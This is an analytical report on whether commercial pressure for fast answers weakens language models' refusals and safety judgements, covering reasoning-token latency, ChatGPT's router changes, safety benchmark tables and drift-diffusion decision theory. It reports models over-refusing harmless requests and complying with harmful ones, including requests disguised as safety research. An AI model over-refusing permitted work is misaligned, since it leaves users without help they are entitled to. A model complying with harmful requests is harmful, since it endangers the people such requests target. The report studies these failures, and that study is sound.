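# Latency pressure and deliberation in the safety decisions of language models

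## What is traded when a language model answers faster?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests, such as one for help making a poison. Latency is the time a user waits for an answer, and companies that sell these models have commercial reasons to keep it short. They can do the same work faster, with better chips or software, or they can have the model do less work before it answers. Doing less may leave out the work that would have shown that a request was dangerous or that a half-remembered detail was wrong.

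### Where the wait comes from

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, in a single pass called prefill. Then it writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens written so far. Microsoft, in its advice to developers, compares this to a loop in a computer program, where n tokens take n rounds. Each round is slow for a single token because, according to *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster serving, the chip has to load all the model's weights (the numbers set during training, often many billions of them) from memory.

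The latency of a whole answer is therefore roughly

latency = time to read the prompt + (tokens written × time per token).

McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, give a fuller version:

L = (ax² + bx + c) + y(d + eB + fBx)

Here x is the number of tokens in the prompt, y is the number of tokens the model writes, and B is the number of requests the chip serves together. The other letters are constants that depend on the hardware. When fitted to latencies for two kinds of Nvidia chip, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation for prompts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

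For most queries, a model spends far more time writing the answer than reading the prompt. *Cassandra* (2026), a paper on running reasoning models on small devices, reports that writing took 98% of the time on one consumer graphics card with few requests to serve, even when the answer was no longer than the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide, *Latency optimization*, offers the rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the latency, while halving the prompt may reduce it by only 1–5%. Anyone who wants a faster answer from a given model will therefore look first at how much it writes.

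### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

A reasoning model writes a stretch of text before its answer, in which it breaks the problem down and tries out approaches. These are its reasoning tokens, also called thinking tokens, and companies often hide them from the user. Mechanically they are ordinary output. The model produces them in the same loop as the answer, so their cost in time follows directly from the formula. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) uses 10 milliseconds per token as an example, which is 100 tokens a second for one user. At that rate

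2,000 reasoning tokens ÷ 100 tokens per second = 20 seconds,

and the user sees none of the answer in that time. An ordinary chat reply runs to about 500 tokens, by the figure in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026), so it takes another 5 seconds. Without reasoning, the same reply would have begun almost at once and ended after about 5 seconds. Most services stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it, which makes those 5 seconds easy to bear because the user is already reading. Streaming the answer does nothing for the 20 seconds before it.

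Real rates are similar. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. It wrote 1,998 tokens in 23.8 seconds, about 84 a second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of measurements from an independent testing company, lists speeds of 55 to 69 tokens a second for the same model. At those speeds, 2,000 tokens would take 29 to 36 seconds. That is a modest number of tokens, since OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

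"Latency" can mean several things when a model reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the time to the first token, which may be a reasoning token, from the time to the first answer token and the time to the end of the response. The time to the first answer token matters most here because it includes all the reasoning that comes before the model begins its reply.

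Developers control this wait mainly through a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level, and Anthropic's runs from "low" to "max". Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, which covers knowledge, reasoning and professional work. The model wrote 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, about eleven times as many, and its score rose from 58 to 66. By that measure, a company can cut most of the reasoning and still keep most of the ability. The index measures capability, so it can't show whether refusals hold up equally well.

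The effort setting influences how much a Claude model reasons but does not fix the amount. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the models decide for each request whether to reason at all, whatever the effort level, and at low effort they skip reasoning on simple tasks. In Willison's test, the model appeared to skip reasoning at both low and medium effort, and the medium run was 21 tokens shorter than the low one. A developer can also set a hard limit on total output, but the model may reach that limit while still reasoning, and the user may then get no visible answer.

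Anthropic also suggests wording for developers whose model reasons more often than they need. It includes the statement that extended thinking "adds latency" and ends with "When in doubt, respond directly." This advice is sensible for summaries and simple lookups, but it looks less obviously right when the doubt is about whether a request is dangerous.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The most direct way to make a model answer faster is to have it reason less. OpenAI suggests setting reasoning effort to "none" for latency-critical work such as voice, fast retrieval and classification. Deciding whether a piece of text is harmful is a classification task. However, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, rejects requests that use this setting.

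A company can also use a smaller model, which has fewer weights to load for each token. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* lists the choice of model first. For time-sensitive applications, it recommends Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at low effort, which limits its reasoning.

A single model can use less computation per token, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or skipping some of its layers. Artificial Analysis warns that quantization increases speed but can affect quality.

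The last place to save time is outside the model that answers. Many services run a separate check for harmful content on the prompt, the answer or both. For example, when Anthropic's safety checks flag a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the company can send it to an older model instead. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the older model produced about 4% of the output tokens. If a check must finish before the answer begins, every user waits for it, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. To reduce that wait, a company can simplify the check, run it on fewer queries or drop it.

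A safety check can run while the model generates its answer. OpenAI describes starting moderation and the answer at the same time, then cancelling the answer if moderation detects a problem. The check takes as much computation as before, but it adds almost no delay to a harmless query.

Several other methods also reduce the wait without changing the computation. Faster chips are the simplest example, and smaller batches are another. Providers usually serve many users' requests together, because loading the weights once for all of them is much more efficient than loading them once for each, but every user's tokens then arrive more slowly. B in the formula accounts for this. A provider that runs smaller batches gives each user more speed but earns less from each chip, so it charges more. McDougall and Sankaralingam describe such premium tiers as selling the "right to not batch aggressively".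 Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a similar tier, offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model, at a higher price and with no change in capabilities. The time to the first token does not improve, but the wait for a reasoned answer still shrinks because the model writes its reasoning as tokens too.

At 250 tokens a second instead of 100, the same 2,000 reasoning tokens take 8 seconds instead of 20. A provider could also reach 8 seconds at the old speed by limiting the model to 800 reasoning tokens. The user waits the same time either way, but the second method cuts the model's reasoning by 60%. So pressure for fast answers doesn't by itself mean less deliberation. It depends on whether the company gets the speed by spending more money or by reducing the model's computation. The distinction can blur in practice, because a provider may quantize a model to speed up its service,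 and the user may not learn of it.

### Three decisions and two kinds of error

Three decisions often affect whether a language model's answer is safe. The model has to refuse a request or comply with it. When a company uses it as a filter, it has to classify content as harmful or harmless. When someone asks it for a fact, it has to give a well-supported answer or indicate that it doesn't have one.

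It is fairly clear why reasoning tokens might matter for refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model without reasoning must decide whether to refuse before the first token of its response, because that token already begins "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". A reasoning model could decide at any point in its reasoning. Removing the reasoning removes that opportunity, though whether models use it is a separate question.

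A model can err by giving real help with a request it should have refused (harmful compliance, a miss) or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal, a false alarm). Either rate alone can mislead badly, because a model can bring harmful compliance to zero by refusing every request and over-refusal to zero by refusing none.

Real models show milder versions of both. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured the two errors in 21 models whose weights are public. These are their results for five of them on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look dangerous on the surface:

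| Model | Harmful requests answered with unsafe content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones, so its frequent refusals added rather little safety. Qwen did well on both counts. Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, so a model's rate of one was practically useless for predicting its rate of the other.

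One number that takes account of both directions is the refusal gap:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a gap of 90 percentage points. Refusing everything, refusing nothing and deciding by coin toss all give a gap of zero. (Al Hasan and Biswas use a similar phrase, "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap", for a different quantity, which concerns demographic groups.) However, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless ones has the same gap as one that refuses 81% and 1%, even though the second fails to refuse nineteen times as many harmful requests. The gap therefore needs to be reported with both refusal rates. A failure to refuse is also not always harmful, since a model can respond to a hostile prompt in a harmless way, and Al Hasan and Biswas count such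 replies as safe.

The other two decisions also involve two opposite kinds of error. A harm filter can let dangerous text through or block innocent text. A model that answers factual questions can state falsehoods or decline questions it could have answered correctly. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy the company had measured, 67.2%. But it tried to answer 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Its higher accuracy and more frequent guessing cancelled out in the test's overall score.

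### The question

With the query and the model's training held fixed, does less computation make these decisions worse?

The cleanest way to test how computation affects safety is to give one trained model the same queries twice and change only how much it computes. DeepSeek-R1-7B is the only reasoning model in the table and has by far the most harmful compliance, but this doesn't show that reasoning makes models dangerous. Different companies trained these models on different data and with different aims, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences largely to that later training. Any comparison of a small model with a large one has the same problem. A company that switches to a smaller model to save time may well end up with worse refusals, which would matter to its users, but the switch changes both the training and the computation, so it can't show which one made the refusals worse.

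Reducing a model's reasoning can make it refuse fewer harmful requests either by making it more permissive overall or by making it less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones. If less reasoning changes those rates to 85% and 5%, the gap between them is still 80 points. The model has become more permissive but distinguishes the two kinds of request about as well as before, and its developer might correct the shift by training it to be more cautious. If the rates instead become 85% and 15%, the gap shrinks to 70 points, and more caution would catch more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones. An experiment that tested only harmful requests would give the same result in both cases, a fall in refusals from 95% to 85%.

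The amount of computation is hard to control. Models tend to reason longer on harder queries, so a study of ordinary traffic could find that longer reasoning correlates with more mistakes even if every extra token helped. The experimenter has to vary the amount of reasoning directly, and then count the tokens, because a lower effort setting doesn't guarantee that the model reasoned less.

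## How strong is the commercial pressure for fast answers?

ChatGPT is a useful case because OpenAI often explains its changes to the product publicly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists more than a dozen changes since August 2025 to how much ChatGPT reasons or who decides that amount. Several shortened the reasoning because users wanted faster answers.

### A router decides when to reason

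Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a router that chose a model for each job. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes a network of models ranging from weaker and cheaper to stronger and more expensive. The router switched to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need it.

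Altman said soon afterwards that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. These figures appear in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an article from the technology news site The Decoder. The article points out that most users don't know that ChatGPT contains different models, so they had never weighed speed against reasoning. The low starting figures therefore don't prove that people were unwilling to wait.

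The first complaints about the router were about the disappearance of older models rather than waiting, and some users suspected, as The Decoder reported, that OpenAI was steering costly requests to cheaper models. Within a week OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and gave Plus subscribers 3,000 messages a week with the reasoning model. These users wanted more reasoning, or at least more control over it.

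On September 17, OpenAI wrote that, according to some users, the reasoning model's answers "can take longer than you’d like". It added a control for thinking time and made a shorter setting, Standard, the default. Plus subscribers who wanted to keep their previous, longer reasoning had to select Extended.

### Distress and the fast model

OpenAI had meanwhile found a second use for the router. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, OpenAI said that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to trick. OpenAI was therefore prepared to make some of its most vulnerable users wait longer because it expected better judgement. On September 28, Willison (2025) quoted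 a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the company had begun testing such a system. It switched models for single messages, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

The plan changed within weeks. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, and said it now handled conversations with distressed users as well as the reasoning model did. When users who had chosen "Auto" or a model without reasoning showed distress, OpenAI would therefore switch them to GPT-5 Instant "to more quickly provide helpful and beneficial responses".

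OpenAI published its evidence on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that, compared with August, responses in real use fell short of its guidelines 65% less often both when users showed signs of psychosis or mania and in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less often in conversations involving emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Such conversations are rare. About 0.15% of users in a given week explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can change the results a lot.

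Clinicians also compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and found that the new model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable ones. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. This is decent evidence that the new model was better, but it can't confirm the 65–80% figures, which have a different baseline.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the fast model on the same test conversations. The share of responses without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in the mental health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% in the emotional reliance test. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores are weak evidence about ordinary use. Most other categories improved by less; for requests for self-harm instructions, for example, the share rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. The model did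 slightly worse on a test of short factual questions, where its hallucination rate (the rate at which it stated falsehoods) rose from 49% to 52%.

Training produced these gains. More than 170 clinicians advised OpenAI, and some of them wrote ideal responses or rated the model's own. OpenAI also taught the model using detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, so much of the thinking about how to answer a person in crisis was done before that person wrote anything. Faster answers are not necessarily less safe, because a model can learn in training some of the judgement it would otherwise have to work out while the user waits. This probably works best for situations the trainers foresaw, and less well for requests unlike anything in the training.

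### OpenAI withdraws the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription, to the reasoning model. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice".

A source familiar with the matter gave a different explanation to WIRED, which first reported the change. According to The Decoder's summary, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The explanation comes from one anonymous source and includes no figure, so it can't establish how large the loss was. But it fits OpenAI's later changes for paying customers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the Standard and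 Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses", and on February 3 it reduced Standard again. The January change also shortened Extended by mistake, so for more than three weeks people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it than before.

The Decoder adds that the December change removed a safety feature that forwarded distressed users to models suited to them. It did, but free users probably lost little. OpenAI had already stopped giving these conversations extra reasoning in October, when it began sending them to its fast model, and the December change made that model the default for everything.

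OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers as well on September 14, 2026, but noted that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The note covers only those two plans and doesn't name the model that takes over.

OpenAI also defended the December change on safety grounds, saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. Its own results, in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), support this only in part. These are the percentages of responses without disallowed content on some of its tests, for the fast (Instant) and reasoning (Thinking) versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. "Jailbreaks" are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals:

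| Test | Instant, 5.1 | Instant, 5.2 | Thinking, 5.1 | Thinking, 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3 | 99.5 | 68.4 | 91.5 |
| Self-harm | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| Illicit activity | 85.3 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| Hate | 89.7 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 92.3 |
| Harassment | 83.6 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 85.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 97.6 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 97.5 |

On mental health, the fast model scored higher than the reasoning model in both generations. With GPT-5.1, sending a user with signs of psychosis to the reasoning model might well have made the response worse. GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.2 Instant on the other five tests, by about ten points or more on illicit activity, hate and jailbreaks. The fast model also scored lower on four of the tests than it had in GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributed some of the jailbreak failures to faulty grading and the rest to a real decline in how the model handled illicit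 requests. Good judgement trained into a fast model can therefore weaken in the next release, though GPT-5.1 Thinking's 68.4% on mental health suggests that reasoning models have the same problem.

These numbers don't show the effect of reasoning alone, because OpenAI trains the two kinds of model differently. The fast models do some reasoning too, since GPT-5.1 Instant already used a little on harder questions. The tests also don't measure over-refusal.

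OpenAI's withdrawal of the router is good evidence that pressure for speed changes products, but weak evidence that free users came to harm as a result. Even with the router, reasoning reached only a small minority of them. The router selected questions by difficulty, and a dangerous request can be simple. Nobody has shown how many dangerous requests it sent to the reasoning model, or how the fast model answered them after the router was withdrawn.

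### Separating cost from latency

Less reasoning makes an answer both cheaper and faster, so a company that cuts it may be aiming for either. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the December change to cost. A router can save money by sending simple questions to cheaper models, but OpenAI's router increased the use of reasoning models, and free users pay nothing towards that cost.

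The way OpenAI treated its different customers also suggests that cost mattered. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, even though slow answers take just as long for them. It seems more likely that their subscriptions covered the computation than that they bring harder questions and mind the wait less, though the second explanation is possible. The official explanations mention speed far more often than money, but one would expect that from a company whichever of the two mattered more.

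Changes that make answers faster without making them cheaper are better evidence of commercial pressure for speed, because a company that cared only about reducing computation would have no reason to make them. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced Pro 500, a $500-a-month plan with access to Astra Ultrafast, a faster service for its GPT-6 Astra model. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans can't get Ultrafast even if they buy extra credits. Pro 500 also has the highest usage allowance of the Pro plans, so the additional $300 isn't the price of speed alone. Still, OpenAI evidently expects some customers to pay a good deal for the same model at a higher speed, as Anthropic does with its fast mode.

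Ultrafast works in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Its buyers can get faster answers without reducing the model's reasoning, while free users who want quick answers in ordinary chats get them from a model that reasons less.

GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, reduces the wait in another way. It can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds. This saves the user time but doesn't reduce the computation. It might also affect refusals. A model that finishes its reasoning first can change its decision about a request before the user sees any of the answer. If GPT-6 recognised a danger only after it had started to reply, the user might already have read part of what it should have withheld. Whether this happens depends on how early the model decides if a request is safe to answer.

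Voice products leave even less time, since a silence that would pass unnoticed in a text chat is awkward in a spoken conversation. GPT-Live-1, which has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. Since September it has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions. Its October successor has a wider range of short phrases to tell the user that it is searching, which make the wait for the slower model easier to bear. But the system still has to identify which questions need the slower model, and it might not send on a harmful request that sounds easy.

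### Who sets the reasoning effort now?

By the end of October 2026, ChatGPT mostly let users choose how much the model thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. Plus subscribers can choose up to High. Free and Go users get a small, fast model called Luna and a "Think" button for harder questions. Business customers still have a setting for automatic extra thinking. Claude models, by contrast, still determine whether to reason, within the chosen effort level.

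Users are often the best judges of whether a question about tax or geometry deserves a longer wait. Relying on them makes less sense when a request may be harmful, because someone who wants help making a poison has no reason to choose the setting that makes the model consider the request most carefully. ChatGPT has also had an "Answer now" button, which The Decoder describes as cutting off the model's thinking for an immediate response. OpenAI's remaining safety routing may partly compensate for giving users this control.

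How long people will wait depends on what they are doing. When OpenAI released o3-pro, a slow reasoning model, in June 2025, the company recommended it for hard questions where a few minutes' wait was worth it. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to those of the faster o3 in every category, but their ratings of finished answers don't show whether the wait would affect users' decisions to return to the app the next day. By contrast, since April 2026 ChatGPT has offered "Fast answers" to common factual questions, such as which team has won the most Super Bowls, when it has a high-confidence answer ready.

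Fast answers don't draw on the user's past chats or memory. That does no harm when the question is about football, but a question that looks routine can mean something else after an earlier conversation about suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy in which a separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes short notes about worrying conversations for ChatGPT to use later. In tests that spanned several conversations, the update improved the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Because the notes concern earlier conversations, the separate model can do this reasoning in advance, without making the user wait.

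Most people still use ChatGPT at its faster settings. OpenAI ran all the safety evaluations for its August 2026 models at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these account for the vast majority of usage.

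## What does the theory of speed and accuracy predict?

During the Second World War, statisticians worked out how much evidence to collect before making a decision. Psychologists later used the same mathematics to describe how people and animals choose under time pressure. The mathematics applies to choices between two options, which is roughly what a language model faces when it must either refuse a request or comply.

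### Wald's test

*Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem using the example of a financial adviser who has to decide how long to watch an asset before recommending whether to buy or sell it. Even a rising asset has bad days, so the adviser is more accurate after watching for longer, but every day spent on one asset delays the next recommendation.

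The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution during the war. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compares how likely each observation is under the two hypotheses. Suppose that a rising asset goes up on 60% of days and a falling one on 40%. A day on which the price goes up is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the asset is rising. This number is the likelihood ratio. If the days are independent of one another, the adviser can multiply the ratios together or, equivalently, add up their logarithms:

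evidence after n days = log(ratio for day 1) + … + log(ratio for day n)

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the adviser keeps a running total, adding 0.41 for each up day and subtracting 0.41 for each down day. The adviser stops as soon as the total reaches an upper threshold (buy) or a lower one (sell).

If rising and falling assets are equally common, an adviser who waits until rising days outnumber falling days by three, or the reverse, will be right 77% of the time, after about 8 days on average. Waiting for a lead of eight raises the accuracy to 96% and takes about 37 days on average. An adviser who fixed the number of days in advance would need about 75 to reach 96%.

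The sequential test saves time by stopping early when the evidence is clear and continuing when it is mixed. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test with error rates at least as low needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. If something else fixes the number of observations, the best method is to compute the same total and choose the hypothesis it favours.

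For a reasoning model, an effort setting is closer to the sequential test, and a hard token limit is closer to a fixed number of observations.

### The drift-diffusion model

When observations come very often and each carries very little information, the running total becomes a continuous, jittery line. This is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to human memory in 1978. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write it as

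dx = A dt + c dW

Here x is the evidence so far, and dx is its change over a short time dt. A is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence moves towards the correct answer, and c dW is random noise of strength c. The process begins at a starting point, which is 0 when both answers are equally likely. It ends when x reaches a decision threshold, at +z for one answer or −z for the other. The chance of a wrong answer and the average time to decide are then

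error = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The error formula follows directly from Wald's test. When x reaches a threshold, the evidence favours that answer by odds of exp(2Az/c²) to 1, so the probability of error is 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²)). By then, x has moved a distance z in the right direction if the decision is correct, or z in the wrong direction if it is an error. Its average progress is therefore z × (1 − 2 × error), which equals z × tanh(Az/c²). Dividing this by the drift rate gives the average decision time.

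With a drift rate of 0.5 and noise of 1, in arbitrary units of time, three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold z | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.05 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.71 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes about 7 percentage points of error per unit of extra time, while raising it from 2 to 4 removes only about 2. Clearer evidence improves both speed and accuracy. If the drift rate were 1 instead of 0.5, a threshold of 2 would already cut the error rate to 1.8%, with a mean time of 1.93.

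Much of the support for this model comes from experiments in which a person or monkey watches moving dots and reports their overall direction. Some of the dots move together to the left or right, and the others move at random. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024) found that the model fitted both the choices and the response times of two monkeys. On half the trials, the experimenters added a weak pulse of motion lasting a tenth of a second. The pulses affected choices and response times as one would expect if the monkeys were adding up evidence as it came in.

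Recordings from a brain area involved in eye movements show something similar. Bogacz and colleagues describe how activity there rises while the animal watches, and the animal chooses when the activity reaches a fixed level. That level hardly changes under pressure to be fast. In *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014) found that the neurons were instead more active from the beginning, whatever the evidence, so the animal needed less evidence to commit to a choice.

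The starting point also seems to correspond to neural activity. Bogacz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Platt and Glimcher in which neurons for an answer were more active, even before the stimulus appeared, if that answer was more probable or earned a larger reward.

These are good reasons to trust the model for choices that take about a second and depend on a simple stimulus. But experiments on monkeys can't show whether a language model weighs a request in a comparable way.

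### Why thresholds should fall before a deadline

A fixed threshold suits a decider with unlimited time and cases of equal difficulty. With a deadline, the decider gets nothing if the evidence is still between the thresholds when time runs out, whereas a guess would have been right half the time. The decider does better by accepting weaker evidence as the deadline approaches and, at the last moment, choosing whichever answer the evidence favors.

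Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that when a decider knows only roughly when the deadline will come, the two evidence thresholds move towards each other over time and eventually meet. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2022) applies the idea to drivers who want to turn left across traffic. A driver needs less evidence before deciding when the oncoming car is closer.

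Malhotra and colleagues showed that, even without a deadline, the threshold should fall when some cases contain no useful evidence, because a decider who has watched for a long time without reaching a conclusion is probably looking at one of them. With a mixture of easy and moderately hard cases, however, the best threshold stays level or rises.

People don't necessarily follow the optimal rule. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, gave ten participants 0.8 or 1 second to judge moving dots. Accuracy declined only slightly as the deadline approached, and a model with constant thresholds could explain the decline. If the participants had lowered their thresholds to zero in time, their last answers before the deadline would have been no better than guesses. They may not have had time to adjust their thresholds during such short decisions.

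A limit on output tokens is a deadline in the same sense. A model could lower its threshold in time only if it had some information about the limit, just as Frazier and Yu's decider knows the likely range of deadlines. Otherwise the limit may cut off the model's deliberation.

Frazier and Yu also assume that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. If it is smaller, the thresholds may move apart, because running out of time can be better than guessing. This exception could well apply to dangerous requests, since giving no answer is acceptable when the request deserved a refusal, and is better than being forced to answer early.

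### One harmful request in a hundred

Suppose that a model must decide at a fixed time T whether to refuse, and that 1% of requests are harmful. Evidence moves upwards at a rate of 1 for harmful requests and downwards at the same rate for harmless ones, with noise of 1. The best rule is to refuse when the evidence exceeds

cut-off = (c²/2A) × log[(share harmless × cost of a false alarm) / (share harmful × cost of a miss)]

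If both errors are equally bad, the cut-off is ½ × log 99 = 2.30. Starting the evidence at −2.30 and refusing when it ends above 0 gives the same decisions, so the rarity of harmful requests in effect shifts the starting point toward compliance. At time T, the evidence for a harmful request follows a normal distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T. The model therefore misses a share Φ((2.30 − T)/√T) of harmful requests, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

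If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the greater cost exactly offsets the rarity, and the cut-off moves to 0. The two rules compare as follows:

| Time | Misses, equal costs | Over-refusal, equal costs | Misses, a miss costs 99 times as much | Over-refusal, a miss costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.08% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

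At time 1, the rule that treats both kinds of error as equally bad lets through nine in ten harmful requests, yet it decides correctly on 99.05% of all requests. A model that complied with every request would be correct on 99%, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging hurried decisions about rare dangers.

The cautious rule misses fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests at time 1, it catches 84 of the 100 harmful ones but refuses about 1,570 harmless ones. At time 9, it catches practically all the harmful ones and refuses only 13 harmless ones. Less time always makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, and the cut-off determines whether the resulting errors are harmful compliance, over-refusal or both.

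### Five predictions for language models

When the theory is applied to a reasoning model, reasoning tokens represent time, and the drift rate represents how clearly harmful or harmless a request proves to be as the model works through it. The starting point represents the prior the model learned in training. This gives five predictions, some of which hold only under particular conditions.

**Returns to time diminish.** The gain from a high reasoning budget over a medium one should be smaller than the gain from a medium budget over none. If so, a company could shorten very long reasoning at little risk, and an experiment that compared only two generous settings might find no difference. But the gains can also be small at the beginning. In the example with equal costs, misses fall from 100% to 90% in the first unit of time and from 90% to 58% in the second, because the evidence must first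 overcome the strong expectation that a request is harmless. Very short reasoning might therefore achieve almost nothing, even where longer reasoning would help a lot.

**A hurried decision-maker relies more on its prior expectation because it has gathered less evidence.** Most requests to a chat assistant are harmless, so a hurried model will usually comply.

Bogacz and colleagues considered a decider that tries to maximise its correct choices per unit of time. If one answer is right often enough, the decider's best policy is to give that answer immediately, without looking at the evidence. In one of their examples, this happens once the likelier answer is right about 93% of the time. If 99% of requests are harmless, treating every request as harmless is already 99% accurate. Deliberation can raise accuracy to 100% at most, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1% to the time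 each request takes. Training that rewarded speed and average accuracy could push a model towards answering without deliberation, unless it also heavily penalised missed harmful requests.

However, a model's starting point may not match the true share of harmful requests. Airavata, which refused two in five harmless requests in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, may start much closer to refusal. If so, hurrying it should mainly increase over-refusal. The prediction therefore depends on the direction of the model's own bias, which an experimenter would have to measure first.

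The theory predicts that a shorter deadline adds the most errors in cases that are difficult but still solvable. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests are equally common and that the deadline moves from time 9 to time 4. At a drift rate of 2, errors remain below 0.01%. At 0.5, they rise from 7% to 16%. At 0.1, they rise only from 38% to 42%, because even the longer time didn't help much, and at 0 they stay at 50%. A test made up of blatant requests, such as plain demands for bomb-making instructions, could therefore show no effect of haste even if the model became much worse on ambiguous ones.

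**More time increases errors when the evidence is misleading.** If someone disguises a harmful request well enough, for example as safety research, most of the evidence the model picks up may favour compliance. The drift rate then has the wrong sign. With a drift rate of 0.5 in the wrong direction and a cut-off of 0, the model misses 69% of such requests at time 1, 84% at time 4 and 93% at time 9.

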